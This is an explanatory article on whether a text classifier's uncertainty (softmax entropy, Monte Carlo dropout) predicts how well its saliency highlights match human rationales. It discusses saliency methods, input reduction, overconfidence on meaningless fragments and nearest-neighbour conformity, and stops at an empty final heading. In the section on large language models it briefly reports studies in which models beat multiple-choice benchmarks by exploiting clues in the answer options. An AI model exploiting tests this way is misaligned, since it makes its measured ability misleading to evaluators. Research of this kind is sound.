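# Does a language model's uncertainty show whether its highlighted words match human reasons?

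## What is compared: uncertainty, saliency maps and human rationales

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, for example "positive" or "negative" to a sentence from a film review. Many classifiers are language models, which are neural networks trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on labelled examples. Along with its label, such a model gives a probability for every possible label. A separate technique, called a saliency method, can give each word a score that estimates how much it influenced the prediction. These scores form a saliency map, which software usually displays as highlighting. The words that human annotators mark as the reason for a label form a human rationale.

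SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, includes "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre". Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) use this sentence to illustrate noise in text in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. The first three words they blank out, based on human annotation, are "artful", "intelligent" and "well-established". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a person marked only "artful" and "intelligent". Suppose also that a classifier labels the sentence positive, and that a saliency method ranks "artful" first, then "film", "genre" and "intelligent", with the other nine words below. The top-ranked word is one the person marked, but the person's other word is ranked fourth, below two words the person did not mark.

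Plausibility is how closely the highlighted words match the ones a person would mark. The question is whether this match is worse when the model is uncertain, meaning that its probabilities are close to an even split. If it is, users could discount the highlights on uncertain predictions without asking anyone to check them. This would be useful because a model gives probabilities for every new text, while human rationales exist only for the few datasets that people have annotated.

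### Softmax probabilities and entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per label, a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2.94 gives probabilities of (0.95, 0.05), and a gap of 0.41 gives (0.60, 0.40). The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and practitioners usually call that probability the model's confidence.

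Entropy condenses the whole list of probabilities into one number, which is low when a single label takes nearly everything and high when the labels share the probability evenly:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.20 nats. For 0.60 and 0.40, it is 0.60 × 0.511 + 0.40 × 0.916 = 0.67 nats. "Predictive uncertainty" here means this entropy for one input.

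As *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) notes, entropy ranges from 0 to log K for K labels, so its maximum is 0.69 nats for two labels and 1.10 for three. An entropy of 0.67 is therefore close to a coin flip in a two-label task but unremarkable in a three-label one. With two labels, entropy falls only from 0.69 to 0.67 as confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but from 0.33 to 0.20 as confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Entropy and confidence always rank texts in the same order of certainty when there are two labels, but may not when there are three. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) share a top probability of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

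All of this assumes that the softmax output measures the model's certainty. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argue that people often misread it this way. They describe a classifier whose logit rises steadily across the training data. The logit keeps rising far outside the data, so softmax assigns a probability of nearly 1 to a point unlike anything in training. Many other functions would also have fit the training data and might have given different predictions at that point. A single pass through the network uses only the fitted function, so its output doesn't reflect this possible disagreement.

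### Monte Carlo dropout and mutual information

Dropout is a training method that reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. It is normally turned off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The same text goes through the network T times, each time with different units missing, so the T sets of probabilities differ somewhat. Their average is used as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. The method needs no retraining if the network already used dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

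Researchers wanted the spread because uncertainty has at least two sources. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from poorly determined parameters. The training data left several settings of the network open, and more data would narrow them down. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. Their example is a coin toss, for which the best possible forecast is an even split however many tosses the model has seen. In film reviews, a sentence that praises the acting and criticizes the script may produce aleatoric uncertainty. Slang that barely appeared in the training set produces epistemic uncertainty.

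The entropy of the averaged prediction can be the same whether dropout passes give different predictions or each pass gives an uncertain one. For example, two passes that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Two passes that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average and therefore the same entropy.

The remedy is to compute the entropy of each pass separately, average those entropies, and subtract:

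$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

The difference is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is how much knowing the right parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. It represents epistemic uncertainty, while the expected entropy, the term after the minus sign, represents aleatoric uncertainty.

| Two dropout passes | Entropy of the average (nats) | Mean entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
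|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used mutual information to choose which examples to label. They looked for inputs on which the model is uncertain overall but individual parameter settings are each confident, because the settings disagree most on those inputs. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so, as Smith and Gal point out, it must be low whenever that entropy is low. If every pass is confident in the same wrong label, both measures are low despite the error.

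*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still introduces this decomposition as a popular one, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept its mathematics and dispute its interpretation. A model with no information about a two-label input might treat every probability of "positive" between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a mutual information of only 0.19 nats. A model that has narrowed the probability to either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal weight on each, gets the maximum of 0.69, although it has arguably learned much more. They also object that the aleatoric term averages over the possible parameters, so uncertainty about the parameters makes the estimate of noise in the data uncertain too. The decomposition therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it is still better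 than no separation. Marjanović and colleagues, for instance, measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout, and if that is the entropy of the averaged passes, ambiguity in the input raises it as well.

A more practical doubt is whether dropout measures uncertainty reliably. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested this by fitting small networks to noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. It compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which work with a probability distribution over functions or weights instead of one fitted solution. The uncertainty of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as it should. Dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly constant everywhere, whether the training set held 15, 50 or 150 points.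 Pooling dropout networks that had started from different random initialisations restored much of the expected shape, but required training several networks. Fitting curves with two hidden layers of 32 units is very different from reading film reviews with a language model, and the paper calls for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, a flat or weak result for "epistemic uncertainty" may come from dropout itself.

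### Six ways to score the words

Leave-one-out, the easiest saliency method to explain, scores a word by deleting it, running the classifier again and recording how far confidence in the original label falls. If deleting "artful" lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, that word scores 0.25. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) classes leave-one-out among the perturbation-based methods, which typically need one extra run per word. The method can miss important words when they are redundant. If either "artful" or "intelligent" is enough to support the prediction, deleting just one barely changes confidence, so both look unimportant. Occlusion is similar, but it replaces the word with a blank value and keeps its position in the sentence.

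The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word instead of its deletion. A word enters the network as an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and the gradient gives the slope of the label's score with respect to each of them. A steep slope means that a small change to the word would alter the output a lot. The slopes then have to be combined into one score per word, and the scores' agreement with human rationales depends on how this is done. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) tried both the plain average of the slopes and their overall length (the square root of the sum of squares). Averaging brought agreement with human rationales close to or below the level of untrained networks with random weights, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel or large values are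 lost among many small ones.

InputXGradient multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value, so the score reflects both how strongly the feature is present and how sensitive the output is to it.

Integrated Gradients deals with a problem at the top of the curve. Once the output is near its ceiling the slope there is almost flat, even for the word that did most to lift it. So the method starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as an input of zeros, moves in small steps to the real input $x$, and adds up the slopes on the way:

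$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores of all the input features sum to the difference between the output $F$ for the real text and the output for the baseline.

SmoothGrad addresses another problem, the noise in raw gradients. It makes many copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient itself is calculated. The network's rectifier units pass positive values and block negative ones, and the method discards negative gradients as the signal travels back through these units. This is meant to produce a cleaner map that keeps only positive influence.

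In a linear model, most of the differences between saliency methods would disappear. The gradient and SmoothGrad would both return the weights, while InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would both return weight times input. Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the methods give different results. Atanasova and colleagues show a tweet for which the techniques produce varying and sometimes contradictory scores for the same prediction. A finding about "the highlighted words" is therefore always a finding about a particular method, and ideally it is confirmed with several.

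### Plausibility and faithfulness

A human rationale is usually a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each word the annotator marked. A saliency map gives each word a graded score. Average precision compares the two without a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. To calculate it, we rank the words from highest to lowest saliency and, at each rationale word, find the fraction of words so far that are rationale words. Average precision is the mean of those fractions.

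In the example, the person marked "artful" and "intelligent", which the saliency method ranked 1st and 4th. The fraction is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. It would be 1 if the two words were ranked 1st and 2nd, and (1/12 + 2/13)/2, or about 0.12, if they were ranked last of the thirteen. Atanasova and colleagues average this value over a whole dataset to get mean average precision, but answering the question about uncertainty requires the values for single texts.

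The score expected by chance depends on how many words the annotators marked, so a plausibility score can't be interpreted without that number. A random ranking of the thirteen-word sentence would score 0.31 on average with two marked words, and 0.62 with seven. In the test sets that Atanasova and colleagues describe, the rationale covers about a fifth of the words in e-SNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other), about 7% in long film reviews and about half in tweets. A plausibility of 0.6 is therefore far above chance on the reviews but close to chance on the tweets. Within a single dataset, too, marking more of a text's words raises its chance score, regardless of the model.

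A high score also does not show that the saliency map is faithful to the model. Chan and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately a rationale reflects the model's actual process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A classifier might learn an accidental regularity, such as that training reviews containing the word "genre" were mostly favourable. A faithful map of its prediction would then rank "genre" highest, which would look wrong to readers. They would find a map that ranked "artful" highest more convincing, but it would misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

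Tests of faithfulness need no human annotation. The usual test removes the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction gets worse. A companion test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction still holds. Atanasova and colleagues mask the text in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measure the total loss of performance. They found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily show high agreement with people, or vice versa.

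A low average precision can have several causes. The saliency map may correctly show that the model relied on words no person would choose. The model may have used sensible words that the saliency method failed to identify. Or the annotators may have marked fewer words than they could have justified. In the example, "well-established" is a reasonable choice, but a map that ranks it highly scores lower if nobody marked it.

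### Calibration, rank correlation and the expected result

Uncertainty scores can be judged by their calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many predictions. For example, it should correctly label 80% of the texts to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. If it labels only 65% of them correctly, it is overconfident. Calibration describes a collection of predictions and guarantees little about any single one. On a dataset that is half positive and half negative, a model that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every text would be perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty would be useless for picking out the texts with poor highlights because it would be the same for every text.

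To find out whether uncertainty and plausibility move together, researchers compute both for every text and then a correlation between the two columns. The common choice is Spearman's correlation, ρ, which replaces each value by its rank. It is 1 when the two rankings coincide, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when neither helps to predict the other. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

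where $d$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and $n$ the number of texts. Suppose four texts have entropies of 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.67 and average precisions of 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.50. From lowest to highest, the entropies rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and the precisions 4, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which sum to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. In this invented sample the uncertain texts mostly have the worse highlights.

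Rank correlation suits this comparison because entropy and average precision have unrelated, uneven scales. Pearson's correlation measures only how close the points lie to a straight line, whereas Spearman's detects any consistent rise or fall, which is why Atanasova and colleagues say they prefer it for their own comparisons. Using ranks also makes the result less dependent on calibration. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant to correct overconfidence, doesn't change how the texts rank by entropy.

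Atanasova and colleagues spell out the usual reasoning about how confidence relates to saliency, which bears on what ρ should be. When a model recognises a pattern that strongly indicates one label, the words in that pattern should receive high scores for that label and low scores for the others. When its confidence is low, it has presumably found no strong indication of any label, so no word should score much higher than the rest.

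If no word stands out, small, arbitrary differences in score decide the ranking, and the words a person would mark can land anywhere in it, which can lower plausibility. This doesn't always happen, because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.03 for "artful" and 0.02 for "intelligent" count as much as 0.30 and 0.20, provided the remaining words score lower still. A negative correlation between uncertainty and plausibility is still the natural guess, and Marjanović and colleagues expected it too, since a model that finds no strong evidence should be unsure and should highlight poorly.

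## Input reduction: high confidence on words that mean nothing to people

If a model's confidence depends on the evidence in a text, it should fall when most of that evidence is removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should have been the ones that mattered to the prediction, but often only one or two were left, and people could make little sense of them.

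### Deleting words while the prediction holds

The importance score is leave-one-out written as a formula. Let $y$ be the label that the model predicts for the full input $x$, and let $p_y(x)$ be the probability it gives that label. With $x_{-i}$ for the input without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$g_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i})$$

A negative score means the model is more confident without the word. Feng and colleagues approximated each score with the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient, which gives every score in a single forward and backward pass instead of a separate run for each word. They report that the approximation selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

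The loop deletes the lowest-scoring word and runs the model on the remaining words. If the prediction stays the same, it scores those words again and deletes another. It stops when the next deletion would change the prediction. The loop compares each new prediction with the model's original one, not with the correct answer.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can miss a shorter result, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search. It follows several partly reduced versions at once and considers deleting any of the *k* lowest-scoring words from each, with *k* starting at five and shrinking as the text gets shorter.

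Feng and colleagues ran the search on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model called DrQA reads a paragraph and a question and marks the answer in the paragraph. In SNLI, a model called BiMPM predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, a model called Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer responds to a question about an image. The search shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image unchanged. They also mention similar results on tasks with a single input text, including sentiment analysis.

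The best-known example of input reduction comes from SQuAD. In the passage, John Jacob Astor gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" DrQA marks the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortens the question to "did", and DrQA still marks the same answer, with a confidence of 0.91.

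After input reduction, the models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA, but in all three tasks its distribution looked much the same as on the original inputs.

### What people could do with the same words

Feng and colleagues tested whether the remaining words still supported the answer, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions and chose the one they preferred. One version came from input reduction, and the other had words removed at random until it was the same length.

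| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred the reduced version to the random cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, overlap with the correct answer) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The model answered all of these reduced inputs correctly because they were constructed that way. On entailment, people scored below the 33% expected from guessing, and their preferences were fairly close to 50/50 except on VQA.

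The contradiction row is less dramatic, since people still got 60.60% of the reduced inputs right. Some examples show why. For a premise about a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue". For a premise about a man adjusting dials, "A man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping". A person would mark the same words. The reduced inputs range from gibberish to quite good rationales, and the averages don't show this range.

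### Overconfidence and shifting saliency maps

Feng and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that models are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. They are trained to give high probability to the correct label of complete sentences, but not to be uncertain about fragments. Earlier work on images used the term "rubbish examples" for inputs that belong to no class but still get a confident label.

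In another SQuAD example, the paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 to the correct start and end of the answer. The lowest-scoring word is "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the probabilities are still 0.92 and 0.88. They stay at about 0.9 as more words are removed, down to "Where did practice Super?"

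"Overconfidence" here means confidence that the remaining words don't justify, not confidence above the model's accuracy. Input reduction never changes a prediction, so a model that is right about 80% of the full questions is also right about 80% of the reduced ones.

They also tested whether overfitting caused the problem by repeating the reduction with copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved it. They didn't expect temperature scaling to solve it either, because it fits one correction to the whole dataset and doesn't target particular inputs.

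The second cause is that the saliency map can change sharply after a minor deletion. In a question about which company won free advertisement in a contest, "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step of the reduction and the least important at the third. The only change between those steps is the removal of the lowest-scoring word.

This is possible because words interact. Suppose a classifier gives the film review from the previous section a confidence of 0.95, and either "artful" or "intelligent" is enough to support the label. Deleting one of them lowers confidence to 0.94, and deleting both lowers it to 0.50. In the full sentence, each of the two words has an importance of 0.01. Once "intelligent" is deleted, the importance of "artful" rises to 0.44, although confidence has barely changed. Feng and colleagues describe this as low first-order and high second-order sensitivity,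 meaning that deleting a word has little effect on the output but a large effect on the other words' importance scores.

In this invented case the shift keeps the surviving word from being deleted, but in the "advertisement" example it leaves an important word open to deletion. This explains how leave-one-out can highlight sensible words in a full sentence, while repeatedly deleting words based on nearly the same score leaves nonsense.

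### Training for high entropy on reduced inputs

The proposed remedy was to teach the models to be unsure about the fragments. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest results in a set $R$, and trained the existing models further to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{r \in R} H(p(r))$$

The first sum rewards high probability for the correct label $y$ on the normal training examples $D$. The second rewards high entropy in $p(r)$, the full list of label probabilities for the reduced fragment $r$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

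| Measure | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy before the extra training (%) | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Model accuracy after it (%) | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Average reduced length before (words) | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Average reduced length after (words) | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Further training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths didn't have this effect, so the choice of fragments matters.

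Fragment length is a weak measure of success, however. The new objective penalizes confidence on very short inputs, so the prediction tends to change earlier and the loop stops sooner, leaving longer fragments that are not always better. Some fragments changed without getting any longer. The hypothesis "a dog playing" shrank to "dog" before the extra training and to "playing" after it, which is not an obvious improvement.

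Human accuracy is better evidence. On the reduced SQuAD questions, accuracy rose from 31.72 to 51.61, well below the 80.58 people reached with full questions. On SNLI entailment, it rose only from 27.66 to 32.37, about the level of guessing, and on neutral pairs it fell slightly. A different remedy keeps the trained model but replaces softmax confidence with a measure of how much similar training examples agree on the label.

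### Reduced inputs as evidence about plausibility

Feng and colleagues showed that a model can be highly confident in a prediction even when the words supporting it make no sense to people. They did not compare saliency maps with human rationales, so their experiment doesn't measure the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility.

A model could be confident on all such fragments and still show a strong negative correlation between its uncertainty and how well its highlights match human reasons on ordinary texts. The search selects fragments that preserve the prediction, and few people would submit "did" as a question. The typos and missing words that Marjanović and colleagues studied are closer to the inputs a classifier receives in use.

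The first step of the Broncos example is more direct evidence, because it concerns a complete question. A person asked to mark one decisive word would probably choose "Broncos", which the model ranks last of nine. That gives an average precision of 1/9, or 0.11, at a confidence of about 0.9. The low rank also seems faithful, since deleting the word changed almost nothing. The highlights are implausible because the model hardly used the word that people need. This single example was chosen to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

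### Pretrained transformers

The 2018 models lacked the large-scale pretraining that soon became standard. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated the experiment with two pretrained transformers, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets. Questions in SQuAD shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and questions in the other datasets shrank to between 1 and 3. In 85% of the SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original. This happened even though studies found pretrained transformers better calibrated, which might have been expected to make them less confident as a question lost its meaning.

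The most common reduced question in SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. Presumably many paragraphs contain one phrase that stands out as a likely answer whatever the question is.

Longpre and colleagues nevertheless doubt that poor calibration explains the fragments. Two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points produced fragments that overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for random cuts. Models trained on one dataset also did much better on fragments from another than on random cuts of the same length. The fragments therefore carry some information that models can use across datasets, although people can't use much of it. In a test on 100 examples, people had an F1 score of 41.6 with BERT's fragments, 26.5 with random cuts and 91.2 with full questions.

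This is a good argument against treating the fragments as random, but it doesn't justify the model's confidence. A word can carry a useful hint without giving the model enough information to be more confident than it was with the whole question.

Longpre and colleagues also tried entropy training on BERT. It raised the human score on reduced questions to 60.7. Performance fell by only 0.2 points on average on the training domain, but by 2.7 points on data from other domains, and by 5.9 for the worst-affected training set. Accuracy may therefore have held steady in the 2018 results because the models were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) uses input reduction as a diagnostic tool. It masks words according to Integrated Gradients until the label changes, then uses the remaining words to look for shortcuts in sentiment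 and inference models.

Scrambling a sentence can make it meaningless without removing any words. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of hypotheses alphabetically and gave them to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the model kept its label in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers tried nine transformations in all, some of which also dropped, repeated or replaced words. On SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences, average confidence fell only from 99.8% on the originals to 99.1% on the transformed versions. People's accuracy on transformed sentences fell from 83% to 49% on SST-2 and from 77% to 35% on MNLI, close to guessing in both cases.

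Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a confidence cut-off could catch these inputs. With the standard model, the cut-off caught 58% of them on MNLI and 36% on SST-2, but accuracy on normal text fell by almost four points. Entropy training raised the figures to 89% and 95%, and a model with an extra label for invalid input reached 97% and 96%. Both methods lowered accuracy by between one and two points. Three calibration methods barely changed how often the model kept its original label. For temperature scaling this was inevitable, because it never changes which label scores highest.

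High confidence on scrambled text is weaker evidence about plausibility than high confidence on "did". A review whose words have been sorted still contains "artful" and "intelligent", so a saliency map could rank them highest and agree perfectly with a human rationale. People also tolerate some disorder. *Out of Order* (2020) cites a study in which they responded to scrambled sentences as strongly as to intact ones, as long as nearby words were still closely associated.

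The effect of scrambling also depends on the task. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) notes that scrambling does more harm on some datasets, such as CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) found that full scrambling drives accuracy close to zero when models have to fill in a masked word. Pretrained models can thus be very sensitive to word order, and their insensitivity to it in sentiment analysis may arise partly because a few words often determine the label.

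*Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examines ordinary inputs rather than fragments or scrambled sentences. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on very few labelled film reviews and identified the words most important to its predictions on complete test reviews. Nine training reviews raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the most important words for negative predictions were frequent ones with no bearing on sentiment. Words such as "bad" and "good" became important only with about ten times as many training reviews, when accuracy had reached 85%. The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so we don't know whether high entropy would have revealed the nine-review model's reliance on irrelevant words.

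### Large language models

Much of a large language model's prompt can also be deleted without changing the output. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied a similar deletion search to the worked examples in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. They kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases and did so again on a second run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the search removed 65% of the characters on average, and 86% and 79% for the two largest. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruned prompts can outperform the originals.

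The prompts of Alfageeh and colleagues did not become nonsense, however. The models mostly needed the identifiers, constraints and logical expressions, while the explanatory prose could be removed. A programmer might well mark the same parts as essential. The search also left the test cases intact, and an unchanged output doesn't show what probability the model assigned to it.

Removing the questions from a multiple-choice test resembles reducing a SQuAD question to an empty string. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that language models still beat chance when they see only the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, also found that large reasoning models exploit information in the options. Some confidence is reasonable here because the options contain clues, but a person would not give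 those clues as reasons for the answer.

There is also some evidence on the confidence a model states when asked, which can differ from its output probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models rarely state low confidence, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found high stated confidence on wrong answers to ordinary questions. A current model might therefore also state high confidence in an answer to "did".

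On the other hand, it could reply that the question makes no sense, which DrQA could not do. This option made a large difference for Pythia, a model that answers questions about images and can respond "unanswerable". When *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) removed about half the words from each question, starting with the less important ones, Pythia responded "unanswerable" to 72% of the shortened questions.

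## Replacing softmax confidence changes which words are highlighted

Leave-one-out scores depend on the model's confidence, which stayed high even on meaningless fragments under input reduction, so the scores may be a poor guide to which words matter. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) still deleted words one at a time, but replaced softmax confidence with a measure of how well the training data supports a prediction. They tested this on a BiLSTM, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions, and a CNN, which detects patterns in short runs of words. Both kinds of network were common before large pretrained transformers.

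### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and conformity

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its representation at that layer. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways have similar representations. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used this to check the predictions of image classifiers against their training data. Their method changes nothing about training, only how the finished network makes a prediction. In the version for text, it works as follows:

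1. Run every training example through the network and store its representation at each layer, along with its label. Wallace and colleagues used the label the model predicts for the example.
2. Run the new text through the network and, at each layer, find the 75 stored examples with the closest representations.
3. Pool the neighbours from all layers and predict the label that most of them have.

Conformity is the share of neighbours with the predicted label. With $L$ layers, and $n_\ell(y)$ for the number of neighbours at layer $\ell$ that have label $y$,

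$$c_y(x) = \frac{1}{75L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} n_\ell(y)$$

The method used five layers of the film-review BiLSTM, giving 375 neighbours in total. If 360 of them are positive, conformity is 0.96. Conformity is high only when neighbours at nearly every layer support the prediction, whereas softmax uses only the final logits. Papernot and McDaniel also compared the neighbour counts with those of held-out examples to get a score called credibility. On images that were distorted or belonged to none of the training classes, credibility was below 10%, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

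Conformity leave-one-out scores a word by how much conformity, rather than confidence, falls when the word is deleted. Suppose that deleting "artful" from the example review leaves 300 positive neighbours out of 375. Conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so "artful" scores 0.16. Deleting "film" may change some of the neighbours, but if 360 are still positive, "film" scores exactly zero. Softmax confidence would probably change a little in both cases.

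### Results on film reviews

The new way of predicting barely changed accuracy. On SST, the two-label collection of film reviews, the BiLSTM went from 86.7% to 86.6% and the CNN from 85.7% to 85.8%. Across four other single-sentence tasks, no result changed by more than 0.4 points.

The saliency maps changed much more. Wallace and colleagues divided each word's score by the sentence's total and counted the word as highlighted if the result was above 0.05. In SST test sentences, which average 20.23 words, conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, softmax confidence 5.79 and gradients 5.32. In "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", both older methods highlighted "fiction" and "clash", while conformity highlighted neither.

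Fewer highlights are easier to read but not necessarily closer to a human rationale. Wallace and colleagues tested the match with human reasons more directly, using the word "terribly", which is negative by itself but strengthens the praise in "terribly charismatic". They made 66 sentences by taking positive reviews containing "great", replacing it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive, so a rank of 1 marks the word scored as the strongest evidence against the positive label.

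| Method | Average rank of "terribly" |
|---|---|
| Conformity leave-one-out | 7.9 |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 1.68 |
| Gradient | 1.1 |

The two older methods nearly always made "terribly" the most negative word in a sentence of praise. Conformity's rank of 7.9 is much better, although a randomly ranked word in a 20-word sentence would average 10.5. Conformity therefore seems to make "terribly" roughly neutral rather than positive.

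Only this part of the film-review evidence measures anything close to plausibility, and it concerns one word. The rest consists of examples that the researchers judged themselves. They say their method has higher precision (it highlights fewer irrelevant words) but slightly lower recall (it misses more relevant words). They did not compare it with annotated rationales.

Redundant words lower recall. If a review praises a film in four ways, sometimes no word gets a significant score. This could greatly reduce average precision for conformity, which might give every word a score of zero, while softmax might give the four words of praise tiny scores that still rank them first. The conformity map could then score lower than the softmax map even if it looks cleaner to a reader.

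The two maps explain different classifiers. If deleting "terribly" raises softmax confidence, a negative score for the word correctly describes the softmax classifier, even if the score looks odd. Conformity leave-one-out describes a classifier that shares the network's layers but decides by counting neighbours. Someone who deploys the softmax classifier can't assume that the more plausible conformity map is faithful to that classifier.

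### Why calibration did not help

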